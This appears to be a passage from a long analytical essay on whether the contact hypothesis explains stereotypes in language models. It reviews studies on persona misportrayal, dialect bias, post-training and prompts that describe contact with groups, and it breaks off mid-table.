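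Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for producing likely text, but this can only be part of the reason. As in the earlier calculation about chatbot users, pretraining teaches a model to match the proportions in its text, so a well-trained model should still describe ordinary life 38% of the time. Post-training could push the share of other descriptions from 62% towards 100%, and so could a setting that makes the model favour its most probable words.

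### Comparing models with insiders and imitators

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. For each identity, members of the group answered for themselves, and non-members answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored) to speak from the perspective of, for example, "an Asian person" living in America. They collected 100 answers to each question from each source.

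The researchers used six measures of whether a model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the imitators'. Two compared the words in the answers, and two compared numerical representations of their meaning. For the other two, the researchers converted each answer to a score on a five-point scale, such as how hard it made life in America seem. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for each question. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to the imitators, for one question about what it is like to belong to the group and two about politics.

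| Persona | Lived experience | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On politics, the models also resembled imitators in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. Answering a question about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Identity made little difference to anyone's judgments of whether a message was offensive, and the researchers found no misportrayal on that task.

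The six measures all use the same answers, so a result of 18 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 18 successful experiments would be. For many identities, insiders and imitators also gave similar answers, so it may mean little that a persona was closer to one group than the other. The two groups differed more clearly for Black people, but Black personas were not among those that most consistently resembled imitations.

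### Why White personas resembled imitations

The White persona was the least lifelike on the question about lived experience. If models misportray groups because the writers of their training text have not met them, it should have been among the most lifelike, since White people are the largest racial group in the United States and wrote much of the English text on the web.

Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race because they regard it as the norm, while people of other races have more reason to mention theirs. The phrase "White person" would then appear disproportionately in other people's writing, however much White people write. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the researchers propose instead that outsiders often discuss them. Both explanations are hypotheses, since the researchers didn't count who uses these phrases online.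 But the first also fits the lower count for politics, because a model can draw on ordinary political writing to answer a question about healthcare, whereas it draws on text about whiteness to answer one about being White.

Post-training might have produced the same result, if it taught models to talk about privilege in a way that White participants did not. However, the developer of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored removed moralising from the example answers used to train it, and the model still showed the pattern on every measure, or all but one.

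Many people who use AI at work do not disclose it, so they may be in a similar position to White people here. More contact with them would not correct their portrayal unless it also changed who writes about them as "AI users".

### Why a group's members all sound alike

All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, the two GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the scale. Models playing non-binary people repeatedly brought up others ignoring their pronouns. Human participants gave more complicated accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

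One possible remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. A temperature of *T* raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

In any case, raising the temperature could not correct misportrayal. If we apply the formula to whole portrayals in the toy example, a temperature of 1.4 lowers the share of struggle from 62% to about 59%. Higher temperatures bring the share closer to 50% but never below it, while the members' own figure is 20%.

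The comparison may also exaggerate how much the models flatten groups, because a hundred women differ in age, income and region, but the model received the same short description a hundred times. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues gave models invented personas of at least five sentences, with details such as a pet cat and a favourite meal. For three of the four models, these personas produced a wider range of answers than any other prompts, including those that varied race or gender.

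### Names in place of labels

People often sign what they write, so names are more closely associated than group labels with text by the people they refer to. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names that are common in one group, such as Darnell Pierre. This generally moved the models' answers closer to those of Black men and women, though not always, as with Llama 2's answers as Black men. Names made less difference for White personas. The method also can't be used for some groups, since no name reveals that a person is blind or non-binary.

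Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested names on five newer open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They had the models write self-descriptions as members of 15 groups, then counted words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for White people or men. Using names reduced these differences, as did presenting the identity as part of an interview. Both methods also brought the models' answers to survey questions closer to those of real Americans. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups.

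These results don't prove that names make a model draw on text written by the group's members, because a name may only make the group less prominent, so that the model writes about something else. A name also doesn't hide the group completely. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025), which replaces nationalities with typical names in a standard bias test, warns that a model can infer nationality from a name and apply the stereotype when answering an apparently neutral question.

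Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between insiders and imitators on models from 2025 or 2026, but there is newer evidence that a label alone can still change a model's behaviour. In *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), three recent models, including GPT-5-nano, answered psychological questionnaires as AI companions of different races. In all three, the Asian male companions scored higher for submissiveness than the White male ones, although the prompts mentioned no such trait. The experiment didn't include answers from real Asian and White men, so it can't show whose view of Asian men the models had learned.

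### Advice to autistic users

A label can also affect how a model treats the person it is talking to. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) gave six models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day. Each dilemma related to one of 12 stereotypes about autistic people. They collected 345,000 answers and compared the advice given when the user disclosed being autistic with the advice given when the user did not.

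Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline social invitations 74% of the time if they said they were autistic, and 16% of the time otherwise. All six models advised declining more often after the disclosure. Most also became more likely to recommend avoiding confrontation, sticking with familiar choices, and staying home instead of going on a date. Disclosing autism made little difference to the advice in dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

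To check whether stereotypes caused the shifts, Wohn and colleagues also had users claim a stereotyped trait directly, for example by saying they were introverted. If the models treated "autistic" as a substitute for the trait, disclosing autism and claiming the trait should have changed the advice most in the same dilemmas. But the average correlation between the two effects was only 0.01 to 0.33 across the models, so the stereotypes explain at most part of the shift. The models may also follow a general rule of advising caution to anyone who mentions a disability.

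One of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed said the advice "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics", meaning advice from people who are not autistic. Others found some of it supportive. This is close to what Wang and colleagues would predict, but the experiment couldn't confirm it because no autistic people answered the dilemmas themselves for comparison. They might have given the same advice, such as telling a tired autistic colleague to go home.

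### Carers' views of Down syndrome personas

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, asked ten family carers and professionals to judge an AI system that plays people with Down syndrome. The system retrieves passages from a collection of public material and gives them to a language model as background. The carers recognised many of the facts, such as the use of checklists and picture schedules. But they found the personas too articulate and relentlessly cheerful, and one thought the system had "scraped websites that talk about Down syndrome".

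The cheerfulness may have come partly from the system's designers, who chose to emphasise abilities over difficulties. It may also have come from post-training. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, warn that attempts to remove bias can lead models to idealise disabled people and leave out the problems they face. A model's output can therefore stereotype a group without showing any sign of prejudice against it.

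The carers were outsiders, though they had far more contact with people with Down syndrome than most people who write about them. Their experience helped them recognise an unrealistic persona, but at least one still generalised, saying that teamwork was never a strength of the children with Down syndrome they had worked with. Ten interviews are weak evidence, but this is consistent with the finding that contact changes feelings about a group more than beliefs about it. Text by outsiders with a great deal of contact might be warmer and better informed than other outsiders' text but still differ from what members of the group would write.

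### Training on text by members of the group

In *WinoQueer* (2023), Felkner, Jang and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether text written by a group's members reduces stereotypes. They surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ people about stereotypes that had harmed them and turned the answers into pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applied the stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person and the other to a straight or cisgender person. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the LGBTQ+ version a higher probability, so an unbiased model scores 50.

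The researchers trained one copy of each of 16 small models on about 4.1 million sentences of national news about LGBTQ+ issues. They trained another copy of each on a similar number of sentences from tweets, which they treated as the community's own writing.

| Extra training | Average score | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| News about the group | 57.2 | 9.2 |
| Tweets from the community | 49.5 | 7.5 |

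The tweets lowered the average score much more than the news did. But half of the models trained on tweets scored below 50, meaning they associated the stereotypes more strongly with straight or cisgender people. Measured by distance from 50, the tweets were only slightly better than the news.

Even this advantage may not come from who wrote the text. Felkner and colleagues found the tweets through hashtags, many of them popular with opponents of laws restricting transgender rights, and did not check whether the people who wrote them were LGBTQ+. The tweets were therefore probably more sympathetic than news reports, which also quote supporters of such laws. A fair test would compare insiders' and outsiders' text of the same kind and tone. The good result for the news articles suggests that outsiders' text can reduce stereotypes too.

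Giving a model information about a group during use seems to help less. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. Another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. On average, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 11% of the interviews set in the United States, 36% in India, 61% in Mexico and 83% in Papua New Guinea. Americans have more contact with Mexicans than with Indians, so American writers' contact with each group does not explain that order well, but India's large output of English text might.

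Wan and colleagues first suspected that the models lacked knowledge, so they added relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit to ChatGPT's prompts. Neither source helped in this preliminary test. Instructions about fair interviewing narrowed the gap between countries, but mainly by making the reporter sound like an outsider more often across countries. The share of interviews in which ChatGPT's reporter sounded like an outsider rose from zero to 49% for those set in the United States, and from 81% to 100% for those set in Papua New Guinea.

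### Countries with fewer people online

If text by a group's members softens a model's stereotypes, models should write more positively about people from countries with many internet users. Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, tested this on GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on web pages popular on Reddit. It wrote 100 stories about each of 193 nationalities, from opening phrases such as "The French people are". A program scored the tone of each story from −1 to +1. The average was 0.495 for the countries with the most internet users and 0.176 for those with the fewest.

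The researchers report a correlation of 0.818 between tone and the number of internet users, and 0.935 between tone and national income. We can reproduce both almost exactly from the average scores of countries grouped into five levels of internet use and four levels of income, so they are weak evidence of how closely tone follows internet use across 193 countries. Tone also correlated more strongly with income than with internet use, and poor countries may get grim coverage because of war or famine, whoever writes about them.

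News coverage alone, however, does not explain how negative GPT-2's stories were. Venkit and colleagues also scored English-language articles from or about each country. For the five countries with the most negative GPT-2 stories, including Libya and South Sudan, the articles were slightly positive on average, while the stories scored about −0.7.

*Quite Good, but Not Enough* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, a later model than GPT-2, described nationalities more positively and with less hate speech. But later models are still less accurate about some countries than others. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested how well four models could predict people's satisfaction with life, and found larger errors in countries with less internet access. Those countries were also poorer, so, as in the GPT-2 study, it is hard to separate the effect of internet access from that of wealth.

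Population may be a better guide to how much a country's people write. *Location Not Found* (2026) compared places that share a language and found that models represented the more populous ones better, though a place with ten times as many people scored only 0.19 points higher. But outsiders also write more about large countries, so this result can't separate the effects of text written by a group from those of text written about it.

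Japan is an exception to any simple link between internet access and how closely models match a country's values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on personal dilemmas with survey data from ten countries. The models were generally more individualist than the people surveyed, with the largest gap in Nigeria. For Japan, where nearly everyone is online, the models were less individualist than the people surveyed and closer to a traditional image of the country.

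### "We are" and "They are"

Web text rarely identifies its author's group, but a sentence that begins "We are" usually comes from a member of the group it describes, and one that begins "They are" usually comes from an outsider. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models complete these two openings and classified the resulting sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

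The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". If 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45% of the "We are" sentences would be. People's writing showed the same pattern. In four collections of web text that developers use for pretraining, the corresponding odds were 68% and 69% higher. Most models did not differ significantly from this human average.

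The models continue a text from the standpoint its opening suggests, whether the writer is praising a company or complaining about a rival team, even though they do not belong to any of the groups in these sentences. The pattern supports the idea that text by insiders is warmer than text by outsiders, but warmer text is not necessarily more accurate. One model described "a group of talented young people" on their way to the next level. Training on more text by a group's members could replace a hostile stereotype with a flattering one.

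Hu and colleagues also showed that training a model on different text changes its bias. They trained several models further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. Afterwards, the odds of a positive sentence were 361% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 550% higher after "They are" than after "We are". Before this training, the figures were 86% and 82%.

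They then repeated GPT-2's training, leaving out the tweets' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them". The biases returned to about their original level or fell below it. The partisans who wrote the tweets had no further contact with each other, so a developer can evidently change these biases by selecting text, regardless of the relations between the groups that wrote it.

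## Stereotypes about familiar groups

Language models reproduce stereotypes even about familiar groups. Almost everyone lives and works with both men and women, yet recent models still tend to portray office assistants as women and financiers as men. Several models have also judged people more harshly when their English suggested that they were Black, although some of the same models described Black people favourably when asked directly. If a lack of contact sustains stereotypes, people should hold the fewest about the groups they know best, and so should models trained on their writing. The contact hypothesis can explain part of this discrepancy, because Allport never held that familiarity alone was enough.

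### Why living together has not ended gender stereotypes

A married couple usually meets three of Allport's four conditions. The partners share goals, cooperate daily and have the support of law and custom. The fourth, equal status, has been much rarer. In many countries the law gave husbands authority over their wives well into the twentieth century, and women still do more of the housework and hold fewer senior jobs.

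When one group holds most of the jobs in a role, contact can supply evidence for a stereotype. Nearly nine in ten registered nurses in the United States are women, so a patient who meets twenty of them will usually meet seventeen or eighteen women. The patient correctly learns that most nurses are women, but may also conclude, without good evidence, that women are caring by nature or that a man on the ward must be a doctor.

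Affection does not remove stereotypes either. In *The Velvet Glove* (1994), the sociologist Mary Jackman argued that a dominant group living closely with a subordinate one has good reason to avoid hostility, because warmth towards people who keep to their role preserves the arrangement more easily than force would. The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguished hostile sexism, such as the belief that women seek power over men, from benevolent sexism, such as the belief that men should protect and cherish women. In their surveys, people who agreed more with hostile statements also tended to agree more with benevolent ones.

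The contact hypothesis is consistent with all this, since contact between the sexes has often lacked equal status. Allport's claim was also about prejudice, and based on Tropp and Pettigrew's work on feelings and beliefs, we would expect many men to love their wives but consider them bad with money.

Gender is also a poor test of the contact hypothesis because contact research compares people with more and less contact, and almost everyone has some contact with the other sex. The Hungarian experiment that seated boys beside girls detected no effect, which is weak evidence against the equal-status defence because the classmates had roughly equal status. But the pupils had already spent years around the other sex, so a new seatmate may have added little, as in Barlow's wallpaper effect.

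### Gender in current models

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) looked for stereotypes without asking models about them. In the study, 23 recent models wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a low income or a job in finance, and set a scene, such as a job interview. The models chose everything else. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's gender, religion, education and other traits.

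The researchers measured the strength of each association by its lift. For women and office support work, the lift is

P(woman | office support work) / P(woman)

A lift of 1 means that the job makes no difference to the character's gender. Le Jeune and colleagues report a lift of 2.2 for women and office support work, so if 40% of all characters were women, 88% of the office support workers would be. The association appeared in all ten languages, as did one between men and business, finance or law. When the researchers pooled the languages and required a lift of at least 2, however, only 6 of the 23 models linked office support work with women.

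Some associations between gender and occupation reflect real employment. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), an audit of characters invented by 12 models, reports that women made up 98% of the nurses GPT-4o invented and 86% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's figure is close to the actual share of American nurses who are women, whereas GPT-4o left out most of the men.

Other errors do not follow the actual gender makeup of occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compared a model before post-training with American labour figures for 84 occupations and found that it overestimated the share of women in nearly all of them. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found the opposite tendency in four models that process pictures as well as text. When shown a person of unclear gender and asked what the person was doing,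 most of the models used gender-neutral words. When forced to guess the gender, all four called hairdressers male at least 88% of the time, though 92% of American hairdressers are women.

If the models had relied on a stereotype about hairdressers, they would have guessed "female". They may instead treat a man as the default person, whatever the job. The people who wrote the training text had met plenty of men and women, so their contact with either group cannot easily explain why one model errs towards women and others towards men.

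### Judgements based on dialect

The racial stereotypes researchers find in models can depend heavily on how they test for them. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They showed the models tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English, and measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer. In one set, every tweet had a counterpart with the same meaning in the other dialect. The prompts did not mention race.

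When a prompt named African Americans, the adjectives GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated with them were all favourable, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives for writers of African American English were all unfavourable, such as "lazy". The adjectives came from surveys that have asked Americans to describe ethnic groups since 1933. Across the models, the stereotypes about the dialect's speakers most closely matched the 1933 answers about Black people and hardly matched those from 2012.

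African American English also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where a short text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

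Those models are now old, but a small replication from March 2026 suggests that some newer ones have a similar bias. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 15 sentences in each dialect. For each sentence, the model had to choose three adjectives for the writer from three flattering ones (intelligent, smart, brilliant) and three unflattering ones (lazy, dirty, stupid). The table shows what share of the chosen adjectives were unflattering.

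| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 45 (11%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| Llama 3.2 | 15 of 41 (37%) | 24 of 44 (55%) |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3 of 35 (9%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |

Some totals are below 45 because two of the models also used words that were not on the list, and the researchers discarded those words. In another test, Claude had to decide whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor. It chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of 15 in standard English. The other two models showed little or no difference between the dialects.

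Fifteen pairs of sentences cannot show how common the bias is, and some pairs differ in more than dialect. In one, "exhausted" became "tired as hell", which is coarser in any dialect. Still, the results point in the same direction as those of the much larger study.

A lack of contact may have contributed to the stereotype. Hofmann and colleagues mention white Americans who report positive attitudes in surveys but perpetuate racial inequality through where they choose to live. People in largely white neighbourhoods may know Black Americans mainly from the media. The researchers also point to online parodies of the dialect as a more direct source. These parodies, an extreme case of text written by outsiders, would lead a model to associate the dialect's grammar with stupidity.

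### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap without using dialect. They tested eight post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. One standard test included questions such as which of two people had not worked hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information 98% of the time.

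Bai and colleagues then gave the models lists of words and had them write one of two group labels beside each. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" beside 14 school subjects. The bias score is

(arts subjects given to "girl" / all subjects given to "girl") + (sciences given to "boy" / all subjects given to "boy") − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. GPT-4 assigned five arts subjects and two sciences to "girl", and five sciences and two arts subjects to "boy". This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested showed significant associations. In related decisions, GPT-4 tended to choose Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management.

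Much of this effect depends on making the model compare men and women. When GPT-4 considered one student at a time, it approved of science for women 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Even that slight a preference can decide every case where the model must assign one subject to a girl and the other to a boy. The word lists are therefore better at measuring the direction of an association than its strength. But an employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking it to make this kind of comparison.

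### How post-training can leave an association in place

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human ratings. They scored the adjectives each model most associated with African Americans from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). When the prompt named the group, the average score rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt used African American English without naming the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain.

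Their explanation is that developers and raters recognise open racism, so developers filter some of it from the training text and raters mark down answers that repeat it. But common collections of rated answers contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of two dialects equally. Training therefore changes how the model responds to questions about race, but not the associations it uses when race does not seem to be the subject.

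A simple calculation shows how large the resulting gap can be. Let *r* be the chance that a model treats a prompt as one about race. Suppose it gives a stereotyped answer 2% of the time when it does, because of post-training, and 60% of the time when it does not. The overall rate is

*r* × 0.02 + (1 − *r*) × 0.60

The rate is about 5% for a direct question, where *r* might be 0.95, and 54% for a sentence in dialect, where *r* might be 0.1. A developer who tested only direct questions would think the stereotype had almost disappeared.

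Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found evidence for such a mechanism by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" was related to words such as "revolver", while others asked it to match "black" and "white" with such words.

| Prompt | Biased answers before post-training | Biased answers after |
|---|---|---|
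| Agree or disagree | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Match the words | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The researchers examined the internal activity of a smaller version of the model as it read the matching prompts. After post-training, it represented "black" more as a colour than as a race. When they replaced that activity with activity recorded from a prompt about race, biased answers fell from 97% to 71%. The model's ability to avoid biased answers evidently depended in part on detecting that race was involved.

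However, if a model treats "black" as a colour, its negative associations may come only from the colour's traditional link with mourning and menace. When Sun and colleagues used typical Black and white names instead, the post-trained model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from random matching. The rise to 91.4% therefore probably exaggerates how much post-training worsened the model's associations with Black people. The same doubt applies to the strongest racial result from Bai and colleagues, which also used the words "black" and "white", but not to the dialect experiments.

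*StereoTales* offers a different kind of evidence that post-training has targeted some stereotypes more than others. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the United Kingdom, and the models, to rate how harmful the associations in the stories were. The models rated associations about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. But the models still wrote gender stereotypes into their stories, so learning to recognise a stereotype does not reliably stop a model from using it. Telling the models to write with fairness and objectivity left the number of harmful associations at 94. Telling them not to rely on stereotypes lowered it to 81, but the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

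### Stereotypes that change with the prompt's language

Comparing places tests the effect of familiarity better than comparing groups, because the group stays the same. French speakers are more likely than Hindi speakers to have met someone of sub-Saharan African origin. If that contact weakened the stereotypes in French text, stories in French should contain fewer harmful associations about this group than stories in Hindi.

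Le Jeune and colleagues predicted the opposite. Before running the tests, they listed the main minorities in the community that speaks each language. They then counted the harmful associations a model produced about each minority in that language, and subtracted the model's average count for the same group in languages where it was not listed. The table shows every significant increase.

| Prompt language | Group | Median increase per model |
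|---|---|---|
| English | Latin Americans | 2.56 |
| French | Sub-Saharan Africans | 1.67 |
| Italian | Sub-Saharan Africans | 1.67 |
| Chinese | South-East Asians | 0.88 |
| English | South Asians | 0.79 |
| Dutch | Middle Easterners | 0.75 |
| French | Jews | 0.57 |

These results fit an explanation based on salience better than one based on writers' contact. But they come from 7 of 26 tests. Of the others, 15 found no significant difference and 4 found fewer harmful associations about the minority.

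Three of those four concerned Christians, who had fewer harmful associations in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi than in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian. The researchers suggest that the label brings different people to mind in different languages. In English stories, for example, a Christian character was often a working-class immigrant from Latin America, and had the harmful associations of that group.

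The results for Muslims do not fit well with an explanation based on salience. Muslims feature heavily in European news, but harmful associations about them did not rise significantly in English, French, Italian or Dutch. However, the test was weak because the researchers had listed Muslims as a minority in eight of the ten languages, which left only Portuguese and Arabic for comparison.

Some of the increases in the table could also arise because the characters are different kinds of people. A character of African origin in a French story may be a poor immigrant in Paris, while one in a Hindi story may be a visiting student. French stories would then link African origin with poverty more often, even if the writers of French and Hindi text had the same opinion of Africans.

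### Variety within a group

People often see the members of another group as more alike than the members of their own. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested GPT-3.5 for a similar bias. They had it write 52,000 texts of about 30 words, such as stories and biographies, about American men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. A program turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning. For two such lists, *a* and *b*, the similarity of the texts is

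(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans, by 0.33 of a standard deviation. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04. The model wrote about hardship more often for the minorities, but the difference between groups remained when the researchers compared texts on the same theme.

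Contact could explain why the gap was much smaller for gender than for race. Someone who knows many members of a group has seen how they differ, and Americans are far more likely to live with someone of the other sex than with someone of another race. If low status alone made a group seem uniform, the gap between women and men should have been larger.

Lee and colleagues cite research in which members of subordinate groups saw their own group as more uniform than the dominant one. Contact does not explain this finding, because nobody has more contact with a group than its own members, so status must matter through something other than contact. Lee and colleagues also suggest that a model writes more varied text about groups that its training text mentions more often, which would not require contact.

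### Familiarity without equal status

The persistence of gender stereotypes shows that familiarity is not enough to remove them. This is consistent with Allport's hypothesis, which called for contact between people of equal status. In 1954, he had clear examples around him of familiarity without equal status. White families in the segregated American South saw their Black cooks and nannies every day, and many were fond of them, but the arrangement gave the families little reason to think of Black people as equals.

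Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that contact tends to reduce prejudice even without Allport's conditions. If so, inequality cannot fully explain why so many stereotypes survived centuries of contact between men and women. The contact hypothesis would become unfalsifiable if its defenders counted unequal contact as evidence only when it reduced prejudice.

The contact hypothesis also does not explain why a model gives a fair answer about African Americans and then picks "lazy" for a speaker of their dialect, even if unequal contact explains why the training text contains the stereotype. Post-training explains this inconsistency better. To test whether equal status matters, researchers could train one model on descriptions of women by men who work with them as peers, and another on descriptions by men who work only with female subordinates, keeping the subjects and amount of text the same. If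 it does, the first model should link women less strongly with supporting roles.

Status matters for AI systems too, because most people meet them as assistants that take orders. Americans' metaphors for AI have come to suggest more warmth and less competence. This change may have a simpler cause, but it resembles benevolent sexism, in which people feel affection for women but have a low opinion of what they can do.

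## Prompts that describe contact with a group

A few studies explicitly apply the contact hypothesis to language models. Researchers tell a model that the user has had good or bad dealings with a group, then ask whether the user should cooperate with its members. Models generally recommend cooperation more often after good dealings than after bad ones, as the hypothesis predicts. However, a model that simply took the user's experience into account would do the same. One study also compares answers across nationalities and religions, which allows a rough test of whether models are fairer to the groups that speakers of a language meet most often.

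### One question in three versions

Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges*, ran what they believe was the first such experiment. They tested three models with 13 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Tulu and NousHermes. One of their questions was whether the user should collaborate with deaf students on a project. It had three versions:

- With no contact, the model saw only the question.
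- With good contact, the user first mentioned having always been in the same class as deaf students and admiring "their dedication".
- With bad contact, the user had always been in the same class as deaf students but found them "distracting".

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate questions like this about school, work, sport, health care and community life. They then inserted nearly 600 descriptions of groups into the questions, covering disability, religion, body type, politics and other characteristics. Half the questions used a friendly verb such as "collaborate", and half used a hostile one such as "exclude". With three ways of phrasing each question, this produced 108,000 sets of three prompts.

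The simplest phrasing required a yes or no answer. The researchers counted "yes" to a friendly question and "no" to a hostile one as unbiased, whatever the user had said about the group. They counted the opposite answers as biased, and the table shows how often each model gave them.

| Model | No contact | Good contact | Bad contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 27.5% | 18.8% | 38.0% |
| Tulu | 10.0% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
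| NousHermes | 32.4% | 17.5% | 42.8% |

All three models changed in the direction the contact hypothesis predicts. Barlow found that bad contact has the stronger effect, but this held only for Llama 2. Good contact changed the other two models' answers more than bad contact did.

Each prompt illustrated either one of Allport's four conditions, such as equal status among classmates, or a case of extended or online contact, so the experiment did not test contact under all four together. Raj and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a prompt covering every condition would have been hard to write.

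### Scores of exactly 50%

The other two phrasings asked the model to complete a statement about the user collaborating with deaf students. The choices were "likely" or "unlikely" in one and "mostly" or "rarely" in the other. The models appeared far more biased under these phrasings, with rates between 44.6% and 50%, and describing contact in the prompt made little consistent difference.

The scoring method may have produced these figures. Let *f* be the share of friendly questions that a model answers with "yes" (or "likely" or "mostly"), and *h* the share of hostile questions that it answers the same way. Because half the questions are friendly and half are hostile, the rate of biased answers is

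½(1 − *f*) + ½*h* = ½ − ½(*f* − *h*)

If a model gives the same answer to every question, *f* equals *h* and the rate is exactly 50%. Such a model would answer that the user is likely to collaborate with deaf students and also likely to exclude them. Because its answers don't depend on the question, they would not show whether it is biased against deaf people.

Testing the three models with three kinds of contact and two phrasings gives 18 rates. Seven are exactly 50%, and another five are within 0.15 percentage points of it. Random answers would also average 50%, but with 36,000 prompts behind each rate, each would typically differ from 50% by about a quarter of a point. The models therefore probably gave one fixed answer in most of these tests. The basic question doesn't show how often the user works with deaf people, so the models had little reason to vary their answer.

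The formula also makes the yes-or-no results harder to interpret. Llama 2's rate of 27.5% without contact means that *f* − *h* was 0.45. It could have answered yes to every friendly question and 55% of the hostile ones, which would be alarming, or to 45% of the friendly questions and none of the hostile ones, which would suggest a cautious model that discourages most proposals.

### When "no" is a fair answer

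Raj and colleagues considered another standard, under which an unbiased model would be as likely to recommend contact as not. They rejected it because an even split of answers can hide unfair refusals. They argue that in research on the contact hypothesis, willingness to engage with a group is the sign of an open mind.

That is reasonable for a question about deaf classmates, but other questions are about whether to promote a group's employees to team leader or prioritise hiring its vendors. A fair adviser would say that promotion depends on the employee, and that a vendor's religion is no reason to prefer that vendor. The models could not give the first answer because they had to reply with a single word, and the second answer counted as biased.

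A better measure would compare each group with a neutral case. If a model rejects promoting Buddhist employees 10% of the time, we also need its rejection rate when the question names no religion or a different one. Without this comparison, the score mixes the effect of naming the group with the model's general tendency to reject promotions.

A model can also recommend cooperating with everyone and still show stereotypes. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) describes a study in which models including GPT-5 and Llama rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of standard German. Asking a model whether to join a dialect speaker on a project could miss this bias, because someone can think a colleague is uneducated and still agree to work with them.

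### Less prejudice or more information

An ordinary explanation for the shift after described contact is that even an adviser with no opinion about the group would give different advice after a good experience than after a bad one. A user who admires some classmates' dedication has a good reason to work with them again, and a patient who felt uncomfortable with certain doctors has a reason not to recommend them.

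To see how this could work, suppose a model recommends cooperation when it estimates the chance of success at more than 50%, and suppose a bad report from the user divides the odds of success by six. The table shows the results for two groups for which the model's initial estimates differ slightly.

| | Chance of success before the report | Odds before | Odds after | Advice after |
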